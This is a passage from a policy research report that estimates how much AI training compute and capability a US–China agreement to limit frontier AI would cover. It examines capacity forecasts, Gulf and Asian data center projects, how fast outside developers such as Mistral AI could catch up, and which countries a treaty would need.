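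Naver might become the seventh. In September a consortium it leads won a state contract to develop two cybersecurity models of around 700 billion parameters each, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). The government plans to provide up to 256 B200s over ten months (The Korea Times, 2026). Running all of them for the whole period at 40% utilization would give about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both models together, so Naver would need to add its own chips to come close to the compute of Mistral's run.

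The Emirati, Indian, Israeli and Swiss developers in the table, along with NTT in Japan, have shown that they can train models from scratch, but not that they can get near the frontier. Rakuten's model is built on DeepSeek's, so it isn't evidence of either ability.

Every from-scratch model in the table whose training hardware is known used American chips, from either Nvidia or Cerebras. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip designer, but FuriosaAI's chips are for running finished models, and nobody has used them to train a large one. Huawei's chips are the main alternative, but developers who switched to them would depend on China instead of the United States.

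A halt to American chip sales would not immediately reduce the number to zero, because Mistral already owns the 3,800 chips it used to train Large 4 and could keep training on them until they wore out or fell too far behind.

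## Projections of capacity outside the two countries

Countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their share in 2031 will probably be about the same or lower, and the most detailed forecast implies about 17%. A list of planned sites suggests a far larger share, but it omits China's plans and includes projects that may never open. The trend also matters because an agreement between the United States and China would have to last for years.

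### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, measures AI data center capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electric power. It estimates that the world had about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and will have 373 GW by 2031.

Europe 2031 starts from an April 2025 forecast of 435 GW by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Europe 2031 assumes that annual growth will slow from about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031 because EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip circuits, are scarce. As a check, it estimates that these machines could produce enough chips for 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031 if half their output went to AI.

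| Region | Share in 2031 | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 255 |
| China | 15% | 56 |
| Europe | Slightly above 5% | 21 |
| All other countries | 11% | 41 |

The last two rows add up to 62 GW, or about 17%.

Europe 2031 forecasts Europe's capacity by adding up existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts (MW). The total is about 2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, with France hosting 37% of it. These figures assume that developers complete most announced projects and that European policy stays about as ambitious as it is now. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some projects will fail, but expects projects not yet public to make up for part of the loss.

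Europe's path to 21 GW looks optimistic. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it will reach 66 GW, and Europe's 2 GW will be only 3% of that. The forecast puts Europe's share at 8% in 2028, before it falls again. To reach 8%, Europe would need more than 5 GW even if the rest of the world stopped building at the end of 2026, and considerably more if building continued elsewhere.

The 11% projected for all other countries is less well supported. Europe 2031 lists announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 GW, or about 6% of world capacity in 2031. The other 17 GW would have to come from smaller sites, such as those planned in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, or from unannounced projects.

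If developers outside the United States and China completed only half of the 62 GW, the outside share would be about 8%. The world total would hardly change, because chip production limits it and other buyers would take the unused chips.

Measuring in gigawatts also slightly understates the outside share. Chinese chips do less computing per watt, so China has 11.5% of current capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, by Europe 2031's figures. If that efficiency gap persists, the outside share forecast for 2031 works out to about 18% in H100-equivalents, the same as the present share.

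Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious scenario in which Europe's share reaches 15% by 2031, mostly because the United States' share shrinks. The share outside the United States and China would then be slightly over a quarter. Because large data centers take years to build, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031 even if Europe had committed to it in 2026.

### Planned clusters to 2030

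*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a Federal Reserve staff note by de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), gives a very different picture. It adds up the capacity of the planned clusters in Epoch AI's database by expected opening date. The table shows the totals from the Federal Reserve's data file in units of 10¹⁸ operations per second, each roughly equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Where the file has no new entry for a region, the table repeats the last figure.

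| Date | United States | European Union | Other countries except China | Outside share, leaving out China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (existing) | 1,401 | 85 | 197 | 17% |
| End of 2026 | 9,972 | 258 | 1,295 | 13% |
| End of 2027 | 15,682 | 278 | 2,425 | 15% |
| End of 2028 | 15,682 | 2,578 | 7,951 | 40% |
| End of 2029 | 15,682 | 2,578 | 10,611 | 46% |
| End of 2030 | 40,867 | 2,603 | 32,300 | 46% |

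The note omits Chinese plans, so these percentages are too high as shares of the world total. If China had 15% of the total in 2030, as Europe 2031 assumes, the 46% would become 39%. Europe 2031's forecast for 2031 would be 20% if it excluded China, as the table does.

China's absence therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. A bigger problem is that the list has no American clusters opening in 2028 or 2029. American companies have probably not announced their sites for those years yet, because the largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Governments tend to announce national projects much earlier, so a list of plans for 2030 overrepresents countries with such projects.

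A few projects also dominate the figures. Capacity in the "other countries" column triples between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030, adding the equivalent of about 22 million H100s. Without that increase, the outside share in 2030 would be 24%.

The Emirati campus probably accounts for much of the jump. A chart description on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents for the United Arab Emirates but only 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as fast as 120 H100s, so the capacity figure almost certainly includes planned capacity.

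De Soyres and colleagues warn that their figures for planned capacity are not a forecast. Their data cover only an estimated 10–20% of existing world capacity. The table is better evidence of which governments and companies have announced very large projects than of where the chips will be in 2030.

### How fast outside capacity must grow to hold 18%

To keep a constant share, outside capacity must grow exactly as fast as the world's. Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which measure different things:

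- Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.
- Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026.
- The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as You found. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually settle at 2.5-fold too.

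Outside capacity must therefore grow between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year just to stay at 18%. If it grows at a different rate, the share after *t* years is:

share = 18% × (outside growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ

The table gives the result after three years.

| Yearly growth outside the two countries | World grows 2.5-fold | World grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9% | 4% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 8% |
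| 3-fold | 31% | 14% |
| 3.3-fold | 41% | 18% |

Third countries could double their capacity every year and still lose half or more of their share in three years if capacity in the United States and China grew fast enough. But if third countries' capacity grew even modestly faster than that of the two leaders, their share would rise quickly.

Countries outside the United States and China had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To keep their share with 2.6-fold growth, they would need 9.4 million a year later, an addition of 5.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW. The first part of the Emirati campus has 200 MW of capacity and will hold about 250,000 if its hardware is as efficient. These countries would have to open about 23 sites of that size in one year to add 5.8 million.

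Rapid growth also means recent purchases soon outweigh older ones. When the total grows 2.6-fold in a year, 62% of the chips at the end of that year are new. Third countries may have received only 12% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. If that continued for a full year, their share of the total would fall from 18% to about 14%.

### Status of the largest projects in December 2026

Very little of the capacity in these projections is running yet.

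| Project | Planned capacity | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, first two buildings | 0.2 GW | Built, not yet in service |
| UAE–US AI Campus, rest of first phase | 0.8 GW | Under construction |
| UAE–US AI Campus, later phases | 4 GW | Announced, under redesign |
| Saudi Arabia, three projects | 3.5 GW | Announced |
| India, three projects | 5 GW | Announced |
| South Korea, two projects | 4 GW | Announced |
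| France and Portugal | At least 1 GW each | Announced |

The Emirati campus is the furthest along of the Gulf projects. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled it in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings were complete. They are entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nearly 19 months after the unveiling, 4% of the planned campus is built and none of it is in regular use.

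Europe 2031 gives no construction stage for the Saudi, Indian and South Korean projects, so some of those described as "announced" may already be under construction. But *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia.

They also found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than one American site, the Amazon and Anthropic complex at New Carlisle, Indiana. Europe 2031's figure of 2 GW is higher because it includes much smaller sites, but it is still less than the 2.3 GW that Epoch AI estimates the two largest American data centers draw together.

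Malaysia is one of the more active places in Asia for data centers. Epoch AI tracks two there owned by DayOne. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times report, describes American and Chinese technology companies investing billions of dollars in the country and straining local resources.

### Power and financing

How soon a site can get electricity strongly affects where companies build data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW American data center and found that a one-year delay would cost it more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. Countries with fast grid connections can therefore compete even if their power is expensive.

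In the model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive countries and Germany is the least. With a one-year delay, the United States drops to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Such delays are probably the most plausible way for the outside share to rise, because American developers already face crowded grids, slow permits and local opposition. Third countries have power problems too. At full capacity, the Emirati campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

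A shortage of money could raise or lower the outside share. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion spent on data centers worldwide, according to the Carnegie paper. In June, Epoch AI projected that five hyperscalers' investment would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would make them more dependent on borrowing or other outside funds. If they cut back at home, the outside share would rise, but they might cancel foreign sites first. Neither seems imminent, since an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

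### War in the Gulf and export rules

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named the Emirati campus as a potential target. Officials now plan to spread the campus's later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect cost or timing.

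How much this matters depends on which projection is more accurate. If the United Arab Emirates never built the last 4 GW, the outside share forecast by Europe 2031 for 2031 would fall by only about one percentage point. The planned-cluster share for 2030 could fall by about 20 points, because so much of that share seems to come from this campus. A long war that also stopped the Saudi projects would remove another 3.5 GW, lowering Europe 2031's forecast by about one more point, and could discourage investment throughout the region.

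American export rules could have a larger effect because they apply to almost every country in these projections. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration later dropped the caps. The November 2026 licensing rules cover Brazil, which accounts for 2.5 GW of the projects that Europe 2031 lists. The Straits Times reported that the United Arab Emirates got access to Nvidia chips by agreeing to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. The US government could offer or refuse similar terms to other governments.

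### American owners and tenants

All these projections count capacity by location, so they include capacity that American companies will own or rent. The whole 5 GW Emirati campus involves American companies, and it makes up about a fifth of the 24 GW that Europe 2031 lists outside Europe. G42 is building the first phase with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. If OpenAI runs its models there, the chips will count as American when capacity is classified by who uses it.

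It is uncertain how many of the other sites will have American owners or tenants, and a site due to open in 2030 may not have a tenant yet. At the end of 2025, American companies seem to have owned between a quarter and a third of the capacity outside the United States and China. If that fraction stays the same, the 17% share that Europe 2031 projects outside the two countries by location would be only 11–12% by ownership. The share by use could be lower still if American developers also rent from foreign owners.

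## What a two-party agreement would and would not cover

An agreement between only the United States and China would cover about 97% or more of the compute used to train AI models in 2026, and nearly every model within a year of the frontier. It would leave out Mistral AI, which might need one to three years to match whatever level the two countries stopped at. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several, which differ on who would have to sign.

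### Two tests of an agreement

Coverage is the fraction of models or compute that the parties control. A separate test, called here the outsider test, measures the capability of the best developer left out. An agreement can do very well on one and badly on the other.

The share of computing that an agreement covers is a useful measure for harms that grow with total activity. Suppose AI-written fraud costs its victims about the same amount for every unit of computing that criminals use. An agreement that covered 97% of that computing could prevent up to 97% of the losses, and the rest would be tolerable. Electricity use and pressure on jobs also grow roughly in proportion to computing. But coverage will fall after the agreement if customers who lose a service in California buy it in Paris instead.

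The outsider test suits harms that one developer could cause alone, such as releasing a model that helps amateurs make a biological weapon or building a system that nobody can control. If one such model is enough to cause the harm, it hardly matters whether its developer has 3% or 30% of the world's training compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task). Its researchers' paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion. Countries outside the United States and China host only about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity, but at the end of 2025 that was roughly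 3.6 million H100-equivalents, or 360 times the size of the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4.

### Three possible terms

The table applies both tests to three limits that the two governments might agree on.

| Term | Coverage in late 2026 | Best developer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 97% of training compute | Mistral AI, whose largest run used 1.5–2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
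| Ban on models above a capability level | 96–100% of frontier-adjacent models | Mistral AI, 16 months behind with its last scored model |
| Halt to open-weight releases | About 94% of new downloads of leading text models | Mistral AI, about level with a leading Chinese open model in programming |

The 97% coverage estimate is based on the assumptions that outside developers used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, about twice the estimate for Mistral Large 4, and that American and Chinese developers used only as much as the known total for 2025. American and Chinese developers probably used far more, which would raise coverage.

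A two-party agreement would cover a smaller share of models if the cap were lower. It would cover 100% of models above 10²⁶ FLOP (August 2026), 91% above 10²⁵ (mid-2025) and just over 75% above 10²³ (2024).

A low cap also does worse on the outsider test. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistral's 3,800 chips could perform that many operations in about three days, and at least six organizations in France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates seem to have passed the limit already. If only the United States and China accepted it, their new models could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP, while Mistral's next one could use 20 times as much. Existing American and Chinese models would stay ahead for a time, but the best new model might well come from France.

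A capability ban has the opposite problem. If the parties set the level at today's frontier, no outside developer is close enough to break the rule, so coverage is complete on the day they sign. Coverage then declines as outside developers catch up. It would be 96%, the figure in the table, if Mistral Large 4 and South Korea's Motif 3 both turned out to be within 12 months of the frontier. Neither model has a score on Epoch AI's index.

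An agreement's coverage is most misleading for open-weight releases. *MAD problem*, an article on AI diplomacy, reports that Washington is particularly worried about the Chinese models that make up most downloads, because bad actors can get them easily. A halt would stop new Chinese releases, but a single release from another country is enough to supply everyone, and France's Mistral Large 4 is already public. In programming, at least, people looking for a new open model would lose very little by switching from Chinese models to French ones.

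### How long an outsider would take to catch up

Suppose the two countries stop at a fixed level of capability. An outside developer that is 12 months behind and keeps its pace will reach that level a year later. More generally:

catch-up time = lag ÷ relative pace

Relative pace is the outsider's speed compared with the frontier's speed when it made the same progress. The table gives the catch-up time in months.

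| Lag when the parties stop | Half the pace | Same pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 months | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 18 months | 36 | 18 | 9 |

Mistral's record suggests a figure toward the left of the table. When Mistral Medium 3.5 came out on 28 April 2026, it was 19.2 points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index. The frontier had taken about 16 months to gain that much. If the two countries had stopped that day and Mistral had improved at the frontier's previous pace, it would have caught up in September 2027. But Mistral had gained about seven points in the previous year, roughly half the frontier's pace. At that rate, it would have caught up in late 2028.

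Scher and colleagues reach a similar estimate. They expect that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they expect the next closest actor to catch up "likely in a couple of years". They base this on 2025 capability rankings by country, which predate Mistral Large 4 and Motif 3.

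Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. All the times in the table are shorter than this five-year pause.

The danger comes when an outsider goes past the frozen level. Just reaching it isn't necessarily dangerous, since the parties would presumably stop at a level they considered safe. To go further, an outsider would have to make progress with nobody ahead to learn from.

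### Would the outsider keep its pace?

Developers behind the frontier learn a great deal from those ahead of them. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of a leader and a follower:

follower's progress per month = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

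A simplified version shows what this could mean for longer lags. If own research stays constant, and a share *s* of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a follower that starts at the frontier's old pace needs:

catch-up time = lag × ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / *s*

For a 12-month lag, this gives 17 months if half of the progress comes from diffusion and 25 months if 81% does. For Mistral Medium 3.5's 16-month lag, it gives 22 and 33 months.

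Gan calculated the 81% rather than measuring it, taking the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario and working out how much diffusion would produce them. The follower in the model is also a rival power with its own large research effort, not a company like Mistral. The example does show that outsiders who rely heavily on the leaders are further behind than their lag alone suggests.

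Diffusion comes through several channels, and a stop would not close them all equally.

**Weights.** American and Chinese weights would stop improving, but those already released would remain available. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed frontier. An outside developer could start from that model instead of its own. Even at a quarter of the frontier's pace, it would close a three-month gap in only 12 months. The order of the terms matters because if the parties halted open-weight releases a year before they stopped advancing, outsiders would have much older weights to start from.

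**Outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which is often much cheaper than having it discover solutions through trial and error. A halt on training wouldn't prevent this if companies kept selling access to their existing models, which Scher and colleagues want to allow. Companies can limit bulk use and close suspicious accounts, but a determined developer can spread its requests across many customer accounts. Distillation should do more to help an outsider approach the frozen level than to help it go further, because the strongest model it can learn from is at that level.

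Papers published before a stop would stay in circulation, and researchers would keep their knowledge. According to MIRI's reply to critics, its draft agreement restricts later research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also makes it unlawful for people and companies from member countries to fund, teach or publish such research anywhere. MIRI concedes in the same reply that a few experts moving to a country outside the agreement could make a large difference there.

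Once the outsider passes the frozen level, these channels no longer help it. In Gan's model, diffusion then stops and the outsider advances only through its own research. If that research accounted for 19% of its earlier speed, a year's progress at the old rate would take more than five years, unless more chips or better AI tools sped up the research.

### Falling training costs

More efficient training helps the outsider. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms and data improve. Suppose the frozen level took 25 times as much compute as an outsider has. At that rate of improvement, the outsider could reach it in just under three years without new chips. If its computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales of AI computing power have been growing, it would need about 19 months.

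The compute needed can also fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2, which is close to two years of ordinary progress.

A fixed limit on chips weakens every year, even inside the agreement, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. MIRI's draft exempts groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer from monitoring. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so today they are a minor concern. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, after three years the same capability would need one twenty-seventh as much, and the 16 chips could finish in about ten weeks. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware, although they accept that restricting research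 is normally a bad idea.

However, the threefold figure may not hold during a stop, because American and Chinese laboratories do much of the research that lowers costs. If they stopped, costs would probably fall more slowly for outsiders too. If costs fell 1.7-fold a year instead, the 19 months in the example would become about 27. A forecast is therefore inconsistent if it removes the outsider's access to foreign ideas but keeps costs falling at the historical rate, and it overstates the outsider's strength.

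### Where the 90% figure comes from

People who think a two-party agreement is enough often point out that the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing power. *MAD problem* makes the argument most directly, saying that the two countries "house" 90% of frontier computing power and so are the only ones with real regulatory clout. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) write that the two "command" 90% of global computing power, although they are concerned with the countries left behind.

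The number most likely comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose April 2025 shares for the United States (75%) and China (15%) add up to 90%. But these are shares of the large clusters in its dataset, which omits most of the world's capacity.

Another possible origin is a count of data centers. A 2025 New York Times article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI. Oxford researchers had checked the websites of nine cloud companies and found 87 American hubs, 39 Chinese and six European, so American and Chinese companies had 126 of 132, or 95%. But three of the companies were American, three Chinese and three European, so the sample included none from Japan, South Korea or the Gulf. The researchers also counted each hub once, whatever its size.

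The cluster data show where chips are, which fits the word "house", while the hub data show who runs them, which is closer to "command". More recent customs records show 82% of capacity in the two countries, so "house 90%" now looks too high. "Command 90%" may be about right, because their share by ownership is about 82% even without counting smaller American companies.

Even if the figure were exactly right, it would show only whether a two-party agreement passes the coverage test. Mistral trained Large 4 on well under 0.1% of the world's chips.

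### The case for two parties

A better argument for a two-party agreement is that it might actually happen. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. *MAD problem* describes a bilateral approach as more likely and as the one officials in Washington favor.

An agreement also doesn't have to last forever to be useful. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an essay on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. It argues that even such a coarse agreement would delay the next stage of the race, in which AI systems improve themselves, because that stage needs huge amounts of new capacity. On this view, the agreement would be useful even if an outsider caught up in two years, since two years is a long time in AI.

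That reply works if governments use the delay to make AI safer or to bring other countries in. It works less well if the two leaders expect to lose their lead when the delay ends. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a likely legal ground for leaving such a treaty is that an outside country has gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. The prospect of being overtaken could also discourage governments from signing at all.

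Finke recommends letting a country leave the treaty after four months' notice, while MIRI's draft requires 12 months. In the scenario behind Finke's number, a country outside the treaty buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period might let that country catch up before the signatories could respond.

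Most countries outside the agreement build much more slowly than that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from project approval to running chips is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. MIRI's longer notice period would therefore be safe against an outsider starting from nothing, but not against Mistral, which already has a data center and could begin a run immediately.

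### Who else would have to sign

Most draft treaties cover more than two countries. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If that is right, France and South Korea have the same reason to sign as the United States and China.

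MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposed bilateral agreement that other nations would join later, with the United States and China as the first members of a council that decides by unanimous vote. Scher and colleagues say a halt has to extend to all countries to be effective, and they expect the United States and China to be able to attract nearly all the others.

Others would start with a different group. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants the United States and China to negotiate with any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign. The countries this leaves out have much less capability, but not a negligible amount.

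These choices affect which of the leading developers outside the United States and China an agreement would reach. Six of these developers either have trained a model that is probably near the frontier or could plausibly train one with more chips.

| Parties | Developers added | Still outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | None | All six |
| The two plus countries with advanced chip plants | LG AI Research, Motif, SK Telecom, Upstage | Mistral AI, Cohere |
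| NATO members and China | Mistral AI, Cohere | LG AI Research, Motif, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| The two plus France, Canada and South Korea | All six | None of the six |

Adding three well-chosen countries would therefore help the agreement meet the outsider test more than adding dozens at random. South Korea would be especially valuable because it also makes much of the specialized memory that AI chips need. The United Arab Emirates, Japan, India, Israel and Switzerland would still be outside the agreement, but none of their developers has come near the frontier.

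### What the middle powers want

Some of these governments are already trying to set rules of their own. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes text messages between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway about a joint push for global controls on AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global body to help set norms and constraints. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president suggested a worldwide supervisory regime.

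In November, Canada signed the Paris Call, which *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) presents as a statement of shared interest in safe, secure and widely available AI. Mistral AI and Cohere backed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Supporting a declaration is far easier for a company than accepting a limit on its next model, so Mistral's support is only weak evidence that it would accept one.

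Some arguments for including middle powers don't depend on their ability to build frontier AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* accepts that policy in the places where companies develop AI has outsized influence, but argues that other countries still matter greatly for how AI affects people's lives. That is a good reason to give them a say over how people use AI, but a weaker reason to think a limit on training would fail without them.

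The disagreement over who controls the agreement is harder to resolve. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a vote on changes, because an agreement about a fast-moving technology has to adapt quickly. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns middle powers that depending on American or Chinese AI would expose them to decisions made elsewhere. A treaty that required France to stop training large models, but let only the United States and China set the thresholds, would create that kind of dependence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate, which might give them enough bargaining power to gain a say in those decisions.

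MIRI's draft combines rewards and penalties to persuade reluctant countries to join. Members would get supervised computing and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and could face import bans on their AI services. The draft also recognizes a right, as a last resort, to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence.

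The historical examples in MIRI's reply are North Korea and Iran, but the leading outside developers are in France, Canada and South Korea, all American allies. Military action against a data center near Paris is hardly credible, and sanctions would be costly for everyone. But allies are easier to persuade, and Washington has a great deal to offer them.

### American control of chips and clouds

Coverage by formal jurisdiction probably understates how far an agreement could reach, mainly because the United States controls much of what outside developers depend on. American companies design most AI chips, and every outside model trained from scratch on known hardware used American-designed chips. American cloud companies in the Oxford study had 63 AI hubs abroad, compared with 19 for Chinese companies, so an American law that covered those companies' foreign operations would apply in many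 countries that had not signed the agreement.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a shortage of chips gives the United States greater leverage over where they go (CNAS 2026). If the government withholds chips from a country outside the agreement while demand exceeds supply, American companies can sell those chips elsewhere.

The supply chain also runs through countries that a two-party agreement would not bind. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and two of the three main memory suppliers are South Korean. The United States has often persuaded these governments to follow its export rules, but without a treaty they could refuse. MIRI counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries whose participation matters because of their role in the supply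 chain. China would have to withhold its own chips too, or Huawei could sell to the developers that Nvidia had stopped supplying.

American policy may also increase the number of chips in countries that a US–China agreement leaves out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to speed up one another's data center projects so that together they can outbuild authoritarian countries. Washington could still attach conditions to new chip sales, but it would have less control over chips already installed.

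Mistral's cluster illustrates what a cutoff could achieve. At 40% of their rated speed, its 3,800 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year, several times the compute used to train Large 4. Without new chips, a training run the size of xAI's Grok 4, roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take Mistral more than four years with today's methods. If the compute needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, Mistral could wait two years and finish the equivalent run in less than six months.
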